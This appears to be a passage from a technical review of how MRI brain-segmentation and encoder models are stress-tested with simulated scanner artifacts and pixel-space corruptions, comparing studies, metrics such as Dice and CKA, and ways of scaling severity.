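The list of artifacts should come from the clinic that will use the model. Wang and colleagues asked a neuroradiologist which faults are common and an MRI physicist how to imitate them, and settled on seven. Motion, aliasing, uneven brightness and signal loss near metal happen in the scanner. The other three, which happen later in software, are scans with the wrong label, scans that do not line up with each other, and skull left in the image.

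Developers easily overlook software faults because radiologists don't count them as artifacts. For example, a program that finds FLAIR scans by searching scan names for "FLAIR" will accept one named "Ax T1 Flair", which is T1-weighted. Developers can often reproduce such faults with real images, without a simulator. *Improving Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Image Segmentation* (2022) describes testing a model on T1-weighted scans of 50 multiple sclerosis patients instead of the FLAIR scans it was designed for, and on the same patients' scans with the skull left in.

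### Fixing the point of entry

A typical brain pipeline aligns the scans, strips the skull (removes everything except the brain), normalises the brightness and then runs the network. Motion and aliasing happen in the scanner, so a simulator should add them before skull stripping. Otherwise it will miss the ghosts of the scalp, which is often one of the brightest things in a head scan and whose ghosts can overlap the brain.

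BraTS releases only skull-stripped scans, to protect patients' identities. Wang and colleagues therefore added an artificial skull to each one, a bright band between 3 and 10 voxels outside the edge of the brain, with a peak brightness of 1.2 times the 80th percentile of brain brightness. They corrupted the scan, removed the band and ran the usual preprocessing. The band has no eye sockets or jaw, but it is good enough to produce plausible ghosting artifacts.

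This order of steps takes one shortcut, because the program had an exact map of which voxels belonged to the skull. A hospital's stripping tool would have to find the skull on the corrupted scan, and might cut off some brain or leave some bone. A developer who has the original unstripped scans should corrupt those and then run the real stripping tool on them.

### Corrupting one input at a time

Wang and colleagues applied one type of artifact per run. Motion, aliasing, mislabelling and misalignment affected a single sequence, while the other three stayed clean. Uneven brightness, signal loss and leftover skull affected all four, because their causes last the whole session. This design lets a developer trace a drop in Dice to a particular input. *MID* (2026) uses the same approach on prostate scans, corrupting the T2-weighted image and leaving the water diffusion map clean.

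A restless patient, however, may move during every sequence. Corrupting only one of the four inputs leaves the network three good scans, so the result probably overstates how well the network would perform for such a patient. It makes sense to add a run that simulates separate movement in each sequence.

### Choosing severities

For each simulated scan, Wang and colleagues moved the head into ten positions and replaced parts of k-space with data from those positions. They sampled the rotations uniformly up to a limit, which they raised from 3.75° to 45° for nodding and from 0.94° to 11.25° for turning left and right. The nodding limits were larger because a head in the scanner nods more freely than it turns.

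A rotation of 45° is far beyond what a patient can manage in a padded head coil. Dabrowski and colleagues put the realistic range at about 5° either way, and only the mildest limit falls inside it. Larger rotations are still useful for finding the point at which the model fails, and Wang and colleagues wanted to test to failure. But the steps should be closely spaced within the plausible range, and the report should mark where that range ends.

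Every scale also needs a zero step, in which the developer runs the scan through the whole program, including the Fourier transforms and any resampling, with all movements set to zero. The Dice score should match the one for the untouched scan. If it doesn't, the program itself is degrading the image, and some of the loss at every other step isn't caused by the artifact.

The severity setting should be a physical quantity, such as millimetres, degrees or the range of gains. The number of movements is a poor choice because more movements do not reliably make the image worse. To compare different artifacts, a developer can also measure how much each one changes the brain voxels. Before their main experiments, Wang and colleagues did this on one example scan by recording the absolute difference in brightness.

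### Fixing the random seeds

A motion simulator draws random angles and random moments. If it draws afresh at each severity, a patient may happen to move at the edge of k-space at 10° and at its centre at 5°, and the milder setting will do more damage. The solution is the same as for a polynomial bias field, to draw the pattern once and only scale it:

θ_i(s) = s · θ_max · u_i

Here u_i is a random number between −1 and 1 for movement i, and s runs from 0 to 1. The program draws u_i and the time of movement i once for each patient, so doubling s doubles every rotation without changing the timing.

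Wang and colleagues achieved this by computing the random number generator's seed from the patient's ID, the artifact type and the sequence, but not the severity. Python's built-in hash function returns different values for the same text each time the program starts, so a seed made from a patient ID needs a fixed checksum instead. The pattern can also change if a higher severity requires more random draws, because all later draws then shift.

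A single seed gives each patient one timing, which may be lucky. Repeating the test with several seeds shows how much of the spread comes from timing and how much from differences between patients. Because the Michigan seeds depend on the sequence, FLAIR and T2 scans of the same patient received different movements. Averaging over 34 or 44 patients evens out most of that difference.

### Scoring and reporting the curve

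The result should be a curve of Dice against severity that shows the spread across patients at every step, since the mean alone can mislead. Wang and colleagues drew box plots at each severity and ran a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which checks whether the same patients' scores differ between severities by more than chance would explain.

The p-value from such a test measures how sure one can be that there is an effect in the simulation, but is a poor guide to how much the effect matters. Aliasing on FLAIR lowered the mean Dice for glioblastoma by only 0.017, with p = 2.5 × 10⁻²¹. For low-grade tumours the drop was three times larger, yet the p-value was higher, at 8.8 × 10⁻⁸, because the scores varied more between patients.

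### What the tumour model did

The mean Dice scores at the harshest setting of each artifact were as follows:

| Artifact | Sequences affected | Glioblastoma (34 patients) | Low-grade glioma (44 patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.907 | 0.868 |
| Motion (3D) | FLAIR | 0.720 | 0.603 |
| Uneven brightness, up to ±40% | All | 0.768 | 0.663 |
| Aliasing, up to 8 copies | FLAIR | 0.890 | 0.815 |
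| Wrong scan in the FLAIR slot | FLAIR | 0.492 | 0.151 |
| Misalignment | FLAIR | 0.666 | 0.523 |
| Signal loss near metal | All | 0.850 | 0.791 |
| Leftover skull | All | 0.890 | 0.832 |

The clearest finding is that the network relies heavily on FLAIR. The same motion on the contrast-enhanced T1 scan lowered the glioblastoma score only to 0.895. This makes sense because the network outlines the whole tumour, and the swelling is brightest on FLAIR. A network that outlines only the part that takes up contrast agent might depend on the T1 scan instead, so the finding applies to this model and task.

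A mislabelled scan, the simplest fault, caused the largest drop in performance. A radiologist would notice it at once, and checking the scan's settings before running the network would prevent it. Every artifact in the table reduced performance more on low-grade tumours than on glioblastomas. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because low-grade tumours are fainter, and broad bright patches from uneven coils can look like them.

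For motion, modelling the acquisition as 2D rather than 3D changed the FLAIR scores by at most 0.003. Rotation alone lowered the glioblastoma score by 0.168 and translation alone by 0.149. Together they lowered it by 0.187, far less than the sum of 0.317, although Wang and colleagues describe the combination as additive. Once a scan is badly corrupted, further corruption seems to lower this model's score only slightly.

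The paper's text and tables are inconsistent in three places. The text gives shifts of 0.5 to 6 pixels, where a pixel is about a millimetre, but the settings table gives 1 to 12 mm. The clean score for low-grade tumours is 0.868 almost everywhere but 0.878 in the passage on uneven brightness. For low-grade cases where a T1 scan replaced FLAIR, the text gives scores of 0.218 without contrast and 0.214 with contrast, while the results table gives 0.151. The lower score might come from the T2 swap, which is missing from the text. These discrepancies don't change the main findings, but the factor of two in the shifts matters to anyone who wants to repeat the test.

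A test like this can show which inputs a model depends on, which faults quality control should catch first and where a curve bends. It cannot rank the artifacts by importance, because a 45° limit, a 40% change in gain and eight overlapping copies have no common scale. It also cannot predict how much performance a model would lose in a hospital. Wang and colleagues tested no scans from patients who had actually moved, and they leave the comparison with real artifacts to future work.

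### Five networks under graded motion

Mathai, Wang and Cross (2020), in *Assessing Lesion Segmentation Bias of Neural Networks on Motion Corrupted Brain MRI*, used much smaller movements and found larger losses. They took the contrast-enhanced T1 scans of 259 patients with high-grade glioma from BraTS 2019 and divided the patients into four groups:

| Group | Patients | Largest shift | Largest rotation |
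|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 64 | None | None |
| Mild | 64 | 2 pixels | 1° |
| Moderate | 64 | 3 pixels | 2° |
| Severe | 67 | 4 pixels | 3° |

They added an artificial skull, combined k-space from before and after a movement, and held back 81 patients for testing. Five published networks then outlined the tumour core, which excludes the swelling. The skull on its own made no significant difference to the scores. The mean Dice scores were:

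| Network | Trained and tested on clean scans | Trained on clean, tested on motion | Trained on motion, random order | Trained on motion, mildest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet Attention | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| UNet 2.5D | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| LSTM UNet | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| LSTM ResNet34 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| LSTM CorNet | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

UNet 2.5D and LSTM UNet had the best and third-best scores on clean images but fell to the bottom half on images with motion artifacts, where UNet Attention ranked first despite having the second-lowest clean score. A buyer relying on clean scores would have chosen the wrong model for patients who move during the scan.

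Shifts of at most 4 mm lowered UNet 2.5D's Dice score by 0.30, while rotations of up to 45° lowered the Michigan network's by 0.19. The Michigan network still received three clean sequences, whereas each of these five networks received only one or three slices of a single corrupted sequence. The targets and the timing of the movements also differed, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

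The pooled motion scores probably understate the drop in performance caused by motion. If they cover all 81 test patients, they include 20 with no added motion. Assuming UNet 2.5D still scored 0.70 on those 20, it would average about 0.30 on the 61 patients with simulated motion.

Two features of the design weaken the severity comparison. Each group contains different patients, so a difference between "mild" and "severe" could partly reflect tumours that are harder to outline. Simulating all four levels for every patient would have avoided this. Mathai and colleagues also did not move the experts' outlines with the anatomy, and they acknowledge a slight mismatch. The composite method reduces this problem by adjusting the average pose. Networks trained on the mismatched pairs drew outlines that were slightly too large, apparently covering both positions, and Mathai and colleagues suggest shrinking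 the predicted outlines before clinical use.

### ROOD-MRI, a reusable benchmark

Each of these tests used its own code and its own scale. *ROOD-MRI* (Boone, Biparva and colleagues, 2022) offers a set of tools meant for any segmentation model. It follows the format of ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to everyday photographs at five severities each. ROOD-MRI applies 11 alterations at five severities, including random motion, ghosting and uneven brightness, using code from TorchIO and another open-source library, MONAI.

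The tests covered three brain tasks: the hippocampus (52 test scans), the fluid-filled ventricles (132) and white matter hyperintensities (159), which are bright spots on FLAIR that become common with age. Analysts first removed scans with visible artifacts, and the N4 program corrected the remaining shading, so that the scans had almost no artifacts besides the simulated ones.

To reduce five severities to one number, Boone and colleagues average the loss in Dice with weights that shrink as the severity rises:

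loss = Σ w_s · (D_clean − D_s) / Σ w_s, with w_s = (2/3)^s for s = 1 to 5

The mildest level counts for 38% of the total and the harshest for 8%, because extreme faults are rarer. Suppose a model loses 0.01, 0.03, 0.08, 0.20 and 0.40 at the five levels. The plain average is 0.14, but the weighted loss is 0.08. The weights make the score more relevant to everyday scans but less sensitive to a large loss at the harshest level. Boone and colleagues say that the weights should ideally match how often each severity occurs in practice, which nobody has measured.

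For their baseline U-Net, which had trained without any corrupted scans, the weighted losses were:

| Task | Clean Dice | Random motion | Ghosting | Uneven brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Ventricles | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| White matter hyperintensities | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

Hippocampus segmentation suffered most from motion, and hyperintensity segmentation suffered most from ghosting. The outputs show that a ghost of the bright skull can fall next to the ventricles, where hyperintensities usually lie, and the network marks it as a lesion. Such false positives are harder to catch than missed tissue, because the total lesion volume may still look normal.

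A network's robustness also depended on how much of the image it processed at once. Mild simulated motion, hardly noticeable without the clean scan alongside, lowered the score of a U-Net trained on blocks 96 mm wide from 0.96 to 0.88 on one patient's ventricles. The same design trained on 32 mm blocks fell from 0.93 to 0.46.

Adding all 11 alterations to the training data cut the average loss from 0.12 to 0.03 for the hippocampus and from 0.18 to 0.08 for the hyperintensities. The ghosting loss for the hyperintensities fell only from 0.28 to 0.19. The same simulator, with the same range of settings, produced the alterations for both training and testing, so some of the gain may be specific to that simulator. Wang and colleagues raise this risk about training on their own artifacts. A fairer test would use a different simulator from the one used in training.

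### Accuracy and consistency

All the scores so far are Dice scores against a reference outline. Consistency Dice doesn't need one, so a hospital can compute it on thousands of its own scans.

The two measures constrain each other. Each Dice score D converts to a Jaccard index, J = D / (2 − D), which is the overlap of two outlines divided by the area they cover together. The quantity 1 − J behaves like a distance, so the distance from the corrupted output to the truth can't exceed the distance from the corrupted to the clean output plus the distance from the clean output to the truth. It can't be less than the difference between those two distances either. This gives the possible range of accuracy on the corrupted scan, for a single patient:

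| Accuracy on the clean scan | Consistency Dice | Possible accuracy on the corrupted scan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.76 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 to 0.95 |

A large fall in consistency guarantees a fall in accuracy only if the model was accurate on the clean scan. If it was poor to begin with, consistency provides almost no information about accuracy, and a changed output may even be an improvement. This is a serious limitation at a new hospital, where the model's clean accuracy is unknown.

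Consistency can also be high when the model is wrong. A network that outlines the same wrong structure in every scan scores close to 1. If a network finds nothing on either scan, Dice is 0/0, which some programs record as 1 and others as 0, so it is important to check which convention the code uses and to count these cases separately.

Accuracy against a reference can also mislead if the simulator has shifted the anatomy or the reference is weak. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) notes that BraTS labels are approximations because they merge the outlines of several experts, who can disagree substantially about gliomas. A drop in accuracy smaller than the usual disagreement between experts may not matter clinically.

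Some reference outlines come from software. In *Rewiring Development in Brain Segmentation*, Dibble, Savardi and colleagues (2025) tested a model for infant brains on 120 scans with simulated motion and report that it was robust. They simulated the motion with the method of Shaw and colleagues, using a single number to scale all the movements. Their reference outlines came from Infant FreeSurfer, an automatic program that had also produced the training labels. The model could therefore repeat the program's mistakes and still score well, so the result is closer to a measure of consistency with Infant FreeSurfer than of accuracy.

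*MID* proposes a way to test a model on new images that have no expert outlines. It builds a reference from clean images paired with experts' outlines, then measures how far a batch of corrupted images and predicted outlines departs from that reference. The result describes the batch as a whole, so it can't show which patients the model failed on.

### Common mistakes and how they show

Ghosts along the wrong axis are easiest to see in a difference image, the corrupted scan minus the clean one. Viewed from the front, the side and above, this image should show copies displaced along the scanner's phase-encoding direction. Wang and colleagues assumed left to right, a common choice for brains because the head is narrowest that way. For 2D scans, the file header usually records the direction. Ghosts often end up on the wrong axis because two popular Python libraries load the same file with its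 axes in opposite orders, so the third axis is head-to-foot in one and left-to-right in the other.

Adding artifacts after skull stripping can make the test too harsh in one way and too lenient in another. The stripped scan has a background of exactly zero, which the Fourier transforms fill with faint ripples and ghosts of the brain. The network never saw such a background in training. Pipelines that normalize by the average brightness of all non-zero voxels will also include the air, which changes the value of every brain voxel. The Dice score may then collapse at the mildest severity and fall little further. The test can be too lenient because the ghosts of the skull are missing, so the failure that Boone and colleagues found with the hyperintensities cannot occur.

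If the simulated severities extend to implausibly high levels, the performance curve usually stays flat through the range that patients reach and falls steeply beyond it. A summary of only the harshest level then shows only the steep drop. The Michigan paper's results table reports only that level, so its box plots, which also cover milder settings, are a better guide to ordinary scans. The opposite error is a range so mild that every model passes.

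Choosing the settings by eye is hard to avoid. Boone and colleagues did so, drawing on their experience with scans from many sites, because they found few measurements of how much artifacts vary in practice. This makes it difficult to compare artifacts, since "level 3" ghosting may not be as severe as "level 3" uneven brightness. A finding that ghosting is worse may therefore reflect how the scale was set. Comparing two models on the same artifact is safer, because both are tested on identical images. A developer can improve the scale by asking radiologists to grade a mix of simulated and real scans without telling them which are which.

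A mean score can hide total failures in individual patients. Signal loss lowered the Michigan model's mean score for glioblastoma from 0.907 to 0.850, but it raised the standard deviation from 0.043 to 0.172. If every patient had lost the same amount, the standard deviation would have stayed at 0.043. If two of the 34 patients had dropped to zero and the rest had lost nothing, the mean would have been about 0.854 and the standard deviation about 0.22. A minority of patients therefore probably had large losses.

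An average distance score can hide scans on which a model found nothing. Boone and colleagues report the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two outlines are at nearly their worst point. An empty outline has an infinite distance, so they exclude it from the average and report the number of empty outlines separately. In their comparison of designs, a U-Net returned nothing for 7.4% of the hippocampus scans, clean and corrupted together, against 0.3% for a transformer, a design that relates distant parts of the image directly. Because empty outlines are excluded, a model that returns nothing on the hardest scans can get a better average distance than one that outlines them poorly. A report should therefore give the number of empty outlines at each severity, and the share of patients whose Dice score is too low for the clinic to use.

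## How these artifacts compare with pixel-space noise and blur

Many robustness tests add random noise to a finished image or blur it, without simulating the scanner. These pixel-space corruptions take a line or two of code and are standard in research on photographs. They can replace simulated scanner artifacts only if models react similarly to both, which depends partly on how each corruption distributes its errors across the image.

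### How each error spreads

Plain noise adds an independent random number to every voxel, regardless of the anatomy, so the errors largely average out. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the average brightness of a structure with 1,000 voxels is off by only about 0.15/√1,000, or 0.005. A network that combines neighbouring voxels can suppress noise in the same way.

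Blur replaces each voxel with a weighted average of its neighbours. In a Gaussian blur, the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and at σ = 1 voxel nearly all the weight along each axis lies within 2 voxels. Uniform tissue stays the same, and the errors are concentrated at borders.

A k-space fault can spread signal farther across an image than pixel-space blur does. The strongest periodic ghosting that Mielcarz and colleagues simulated puts copies of the head 80 voxels away, at 18% of its strength. If a ghost covers a structure of 1,000 voxels, it changes most of them in the same direction, so averaging over the structure doesn't cancel the error. If a network processes the scan in small blocks, the block containing the ghost may not include the tissue that produced it.

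Motion ghosts are formed from the patient's own anatomy. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Iterative Learning for Joint Image Denoising and Motion Artifact Correction* that motion artifacts closely resemble some of the natural texture of a brain scan, while additive noise is largely independent of it. They therefore built one network to remove noise and another to remove motion artifacts. When they ran the motion network more than about five times on the same scan, it began to smooth away real detail.

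### Where the line is thin

Blur is also a change to k-space. A Gaussian blur multiplies every k-space value by

W(f) = e^(−2π²σ²f²)

where f is the number of waves per voxel, from 0 at the centre of k-space to 0.5 at the edge. With σ = 1, waves 8 voxels long keep 73% of their strength, waves 4 voxels long keep 29%, and the finest detail almost vanishes. The blur removes fine detail as a k-space cutoff does, but its smooth window avoids the ringing.

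Some blur tests are harsher than the matching k-space test. The strongest cutoff in the study by Mielcarz and colleagues removes waves shorter than about 4.5 voxels along one axis. Their strongest blur, with σ = 1.4, halves the amplitude of waves 7.5 voxels long in every direction.

Shaw and colleagues, in their 2021 paper on segmentation uncertainty, note that patient movement can resemble blurring or ringing at the level of single voxels, and that human raters have trouble telling these artifacts apart. Movement and blur differ more clearly in k-space, where blur only weakens values, while movement also changes their phase.

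### Noise in a magnitude image

Noise enters a real scan while the scanner records k-space. Every measurement has a real and an imaginary part, and each part picks up its own Gaussian noise. The inverse Fourier transform keeps the noise Gaussian, but taking the magnitude does not. If A is the true brightness of a voxel, its stored value is

M = √((A + n₁)² + n₂²)

where n₁ and n₂ are independent Gaussian random numbers with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. M then follows the Rician distribution, and *Rician Likelihood Loss for Quantitative MRI With Self‐Supervised Deep Learning* gives its density as

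p(M) = (M/σ²) · e^(−(M² + A²)/(2σ²)) · I₀(M·A/σ²)

with I₀ a standard mathematical function, the modified Bessel function of order zero. The average of M is always higher than A, because the squared noise cannot cancel. The gap is widest where the signal is weak:

| True signal | Average stored value |
|---|---|
| 0 (air) | 1.25σ |
| σ | 1.55σ |
| 2σ | 2.27σ |
| 5σ | 5.10σ |

In bright tissue, Rician noise is nearly the same as Gaussian noise. According to *MRI at low field*, a review of software for weak-magnet scanners, the two differ clearly when the signal is less than twice the noise. Rician noise brightens dark regions and reduces their contrast. For example, air and a tissue whose true brightness equals the noise level σ should differ by σ, but on average they differ by only 0.30σ. Gaussian noise added directly to the magnitude image doesn't change the average contrast, but it produces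 negative values, which a real magnitude image cannot contain.

The Rician formula assumes a single coil or a SENSE reconstruction. According to *ACID*, a toolbox for processing diffusion scans, the noise follows a noncentral chi distribution when the scanner combines several coils by summing their squares. With eight coils, the average signal in air is about 3.9 times the noise level of a single coil, compared with 1.25 times when only one coil is used.

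Squaring the image turns the Rician excess into a constant, because the average of M² is A² + 2σ². *Laplacian Eigenmaps Network-Based Nonlocal Means Method for MR Image Denoising* uses this to estimate the noise from the dark background. A developer can do the same to estimate the noise already in a "clean" scan before adding more. This method doesn't work on skull-stripped scans, where software has set the background to zero.

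Simulators differ in the kind of noise they add and when they add it. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* uses Gaussian noise for simplicity and adds it after blurring the image. The order matters because a 3D blur with σ = 1 voxel reduces noise already in the image to about 15% of its original strength. Shaw and colleagues instead add complex noise to k-space before removing the outer lines, because a scanner that skips those lines doesn't record their noise either. The signal-to-noise ratio in their training ranges from 20 decibels, where the noise has a tenth of the signal's strength, to −10 decibels, where it is about three times as strong as the signal.

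*Data augmentation for deep learning based accelerated MRI reconstruction with limited data* (2021) found that training a reconstruction network on altered images improved its reconstructions when the method preserved the noise distribution of the measurements. When the method did not preserve it, reconstructions were significantly worse than with no altered images.

### Five encoders, seven corruptions

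Mielcarz and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of k-space and pixel-space corruptions. They tested five pretrained 3D encoders, which are networks that condense a scan into an embedding, a list of 512 to 2,048 numbers that other software can use. They took four sequences from each of 95 patients with diffuse glioma in BraTS-Africa, a collection from six diagnostic centres in Nigeria with 1.5-tesla scanners. Applying seven corruptions at five settings to every scan gave 13,300 corrupted volumes.

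Three corruptions altered k-space: spikes, periodic ghosting and a cutoff that causes ringing. The other four altered the image directly:

| Corruption | Setting | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rician noise | σ, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 | 0.07 to 0.15 |
| Gaussian blur | σ, in voxels | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Bias field (paraboloid) | λ | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Gamma (raising each value to a power) | Power | 0.4 to 2.0 |

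The gamma settings lie on both sides of 1, the power that leaves the image unchanged, so they don't form a scale from mild to severe.

To measure how much an encoder's output changed, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Imagine a table with 95 rows and 95 columns that lists how similar each patient's embedding is to every other patient's. One such table describes the clean scans and another the corrupted ones, and CKA measures how well the two agree. A value of 1 means that the patients keep the same relationships to one another, and a value near 0 means that those relationships are gone. The formula is

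CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y hold the clean and corrupted embeddings, one patient per row, after subtracting the average embedding from each set. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

| Encoder | Pretraining data | Noise | Blur | Ghosting | Spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DINO | About 100,000 volumes of many organs | Small change | Small change | Small change | Gradual loss |
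| NeuroVFM | 5.24 million brain volumes | Small change | Small change | Small change | Large change |
| Neuro-SimCLR | 44,958 brain scans | Clear change | Small change | Small change | Large change |
| BrainFM | About 7,800 brain images | Large change | Gradual loss | Large change | Large change |
| BrainIAC | 32,015 brain scans | Large change | Gradual loss | CKA near 0 | CKA near 0 |

Which artifact does the most harm therefore depends on the encoder. Spikes were the main weakness of NeuroVFM, and ghosting affected it little, while ghosting badly degraded BrainFM and BrainIAC. The bias field lowered CKA most consistently across the five encoders. Neither more training data nor a focus on the brain guaranteed stability, since 3DINO did best overall and is not a brain model. The encoders differ in design, data and training method, so we can't tell from this comparison why some are more stable.

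BrainIAC's preprocessing normalises brightness over all non-zero voxels, so any corruption that adds signal to the background of a skull-stripped scan also changes the brain's values. This could explain part of its collapse on the k-space corruptions. BrainFM's training included estimating the bias field, which favours retaining shading information in its embedding, so a change in the embedding when shading is added is not necessarily a fault.

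CKA subtracts the average embedding, which hides any shift that all patients share. If ghosting moved every embedding by the same amount, CKA would stay at 1, but a classifier trained on clean embeddings might then mislabel every patient. A two-dimensional plot of NeuroVFM's embeddings showed separate clusters for different artifacts, even though its CKA was high for several of them.

CKA also stays above 0 for unrelated data when there are few patients. If the embeddings spread evenly over r directions, two unrelated sets of 95 embeddings score about r/(r + 95), or 0.17 for 20 directions and 0.34 for 50. 3DINO's embeddings spread over the most directions, which could raise its CKA slightly, but the effect is too small to explain the gap between 3DINO and BrainIAC. Mielcarz and colleagues measured this spread with a score called RankMe, and it hardly changed for most models, even where CKA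 fell sharply.

Embeddings are only indirectly related to clinical results, so the researchers also ran TumorSynth, a separate model that outlines the tumour and 17 healthy tissue classes. Ghosting lowered its consistency Dice the most, from 0.79 at the mildest setting to 0.69 at the strongest, and led TumorSynth to outline tissue outside the head. Rician noise had the second-largest effect and spikes the third. Blur, bias field, ringing and gamma had smaller effects.

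The mildest ghosting lowered average Dice by 0.21, twice as much as the next four steps combined. Its ghosts were 0.10 times as strong as the anatomy, compared with 0.18 at the strongest setting. Dice falls most steeply between no ghosting and the mildest setting, where the study has no measurements. The average also gives each of the 18 labels equal weight, so small structures, which lose Dice easily, may account for much of the drop.

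### Other studies, other rankings

Shet, Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation*, found nearly the reverse. They trained nnU-Net, which configures a U-Net for each dataset, to outline brain tumours and tested it on scans from 271 patients under four pixel-space corruptions. The strongest bias field lowered the mean Dice score from 0.900 to 0.882, and blur also had a visible effect. Noise and gamma changes had almost none.

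Different noise settings probably explain much of the disagreement over noise. Shet and colleagues used noise of at most 0.20 times the standard deviation of brightness within the brain. If brain voxels on a scale from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.15, their strongest noise has σ = 0.03, less than half the mildest noise Mielcarz and colleagues used. Shet and colleagues also added noise only inside the brain, so the air stayed black. In addition, nnU-Net's standard training already includes random noise, blur and gamma changes, but no bias fields.

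Their network's uncertainty also gave little warning of its errors. Under the strongest bias field, its average uncertainty rose by about 5%, while its calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose by about 25%.

*Complex Style Image Transformations for Domain Generalization in Medical Images* (Spanos, Arsenos et al., 2024) used TorchIO to corrupt heart scans. Its baseline network scored between 82 and 92 out of 100 on every heart structure under simulated motion, ghosting and bias fields, but about 1 with spikes. *Segmenting Medical MRI via Recurrent Decoding Cell* (2019) used BrainWeb, a public set of simulated brain scans. Segmentation scores fell steadily as noise increased, while the paper's own network stayed above 99% under uneven brightness.

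| Study | Task | Most harmful | Least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mielcarz and colleagues | Tumour and brain tissue | Ghosting, then noise | Blur, bias field, ringing, gamma |
| Shet and colleagues | Brain tumour | Bias field, blur | Noise, gamma |
| Spanos and colleagues | Heart | Spikes | Motion, ghosting, bias field |
| *Segmenting Medical MRI via Recurrent Decoding Cell* | Brain tissue | Noise | Bias field |

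Each ranking holds only for its own settings, since a ghost strength of 0.18, a blur of 1.4 voxels and a noise level of 0.15 have no common unit. Using the same severity labels for different artifacts doesn't make their levels comparable. *MID*, for example, applies "mild", "moderate" and "severe" to ghosting, Rician noise and motion.

### Putting severities on one scale

One way to compare corruptions fairly is to choose settings that change the image by the same amount, for instance by the same root-mean-square error. For a uniform head with a brightness of 1 that fills 140 of 240 voxels along the ghosting axis, the strongest ghosting setting of Mielcarz and colleagues gives an error of 0.33. Gaussian noise would need σ = 0.33 to match it, which is more than twice their strongest noise setting. If the tissue has a brightness of 0.45, the ghosts are fainter and σ = 0.15 is enough.

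At that lower brightness, their five ghosting settings correspond to noise between 0.08 and 0.15, close to the noise range they used. The two corruptions would then have been about equally strong, yet ghosting still harmed TumorSynth more. On a sequence with brighter tissue, the ghosting would have been stronger than the noise.

Matching by error weights every voxel equally and ignores the pattern of the error. Shaw and colleagues tested related measures on 140 scans with simulated artifacts. The Dice score for grey matter had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the signal-to-noise ratio and 0.20 with the contrast between grey and white matter, and the latter could be due to chance. The correlation with their network's own estimate of uncertainty was much stronger, at −0.85, but the network had trained on artifacts from the same simulator, and the estimate applies only to that network.

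Radiologists could instead rate the images, and the developer could pick settings that receive the same grade. This assumes that the faults that bother a radiologist also make the model less accurate. Shaw and colleagues show a brain scan that analysts had rejected as unusable because of motion, although the artifact lay below the brain and would not have affected an outline of the grey matter. Ratings also vary from person to person. *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations* (Vaish, Meister and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version of this approach, setting five levels for each of 14 corruptions with advice from experienced MRI technicians.

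Settings could also match how often a fault occurs, so that each "severe" level is as bad as the worst 1% of scans in a hospital. This is the most useful scale for deciding which fault to fix. Suppose a model loses 0.03 in Dice on the 16% of sequences with moderate or severe motion, and 0.20 on the one sequence in 200 with spikes. Motion then lowers average Dice by 0.0048 and spikes lower it by 0.001, although spikes do far more damage to each sequence they affect.

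Matching by frequency requires measurements that Boone and colleagues found lacking, and they add that such measurements are hard to translate into simulator settings. The frequencies would also differ between hospitals, because scans show more motion at a clinic with many small children and more noise at one with a low-field scanner.

Some benchmarks for photographs scale each corruption by the damage it does to one fixed reference model, then test other models on that scale. The scale therefore depends on the reference model's weaknesses, and a corruption that this model tolerates well would look mild for every model. Boone and colleagues did not use a reference model, so that developers can test a single model without training a second one.

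### Does robustness carry over?

A developer could still rely on noise and blur if models robust to them were also robust to MRI artifacts. Research on photographs suggests that this depends on how similar the corruptions are. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) trained networks on different kinds of altered images and tested them on motion blur, which none had trained on. Geometric alterations helped considerably, but colour alterations did not. The perceptual similarity between the training alterations and the test corruption strongly predicted the error. If the same holds for MRI, training on blur should help with a k-space cutoff, and training on noise should help with the noise-like errors of random undersampling, but neither should help much with ghosts.

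Vaish and colleagues provide the most detailed test on MRI. They trained nnU-Net on heart and prostate scans and applied their 14 corruptions, including random motion, ghosting, bias fields, spikes and undersampling, only to the test scans. The standard training alterations include Gaussian noise, blur and six others. They also tried adding MixUp, which blends two training scans and their outlines, and Auxiliary Fourier Augmentation (AFA), which adds a random value at one point of the image's Fourier transform.

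| Training alterations | Heart, original | Heart, corrupted | Prostate, original | Prostate, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.891 | 0.755 | 0.789 | 0.705 |
| nnU-Net standard set | 0.925 | 0.801 | 0.825 | 0.730 |
| Standard set, MixUp and AFA | 0.921 | 0.862 | 0.829 | 0.770 |

The standard set improved scores on corrupted scans mostly by making the model better overall. For the heart, it raised the Dice score by 0.046 on corrupted scans and by 0.034 on the original scans, so the loss due to corruption shrank only from 0.136 to 0.124. For the prostate, that loss grew from 0.084 to 0.095.

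The results for single corruptions fit the similarity rule. The standard set worked well against rotation, scaling, contrast changes and lower resolution, which all overlap with its own alterations. It did not fully overcome bias fields, ghosting, motion, spikes or undersampling. It also fell short on Rician noise and smoothing, even though it contains Gaussian noise and blur. A model that passes a test with one kind or strength of noise may therefore fail with another. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of noise and blur from those of the other six alterations.

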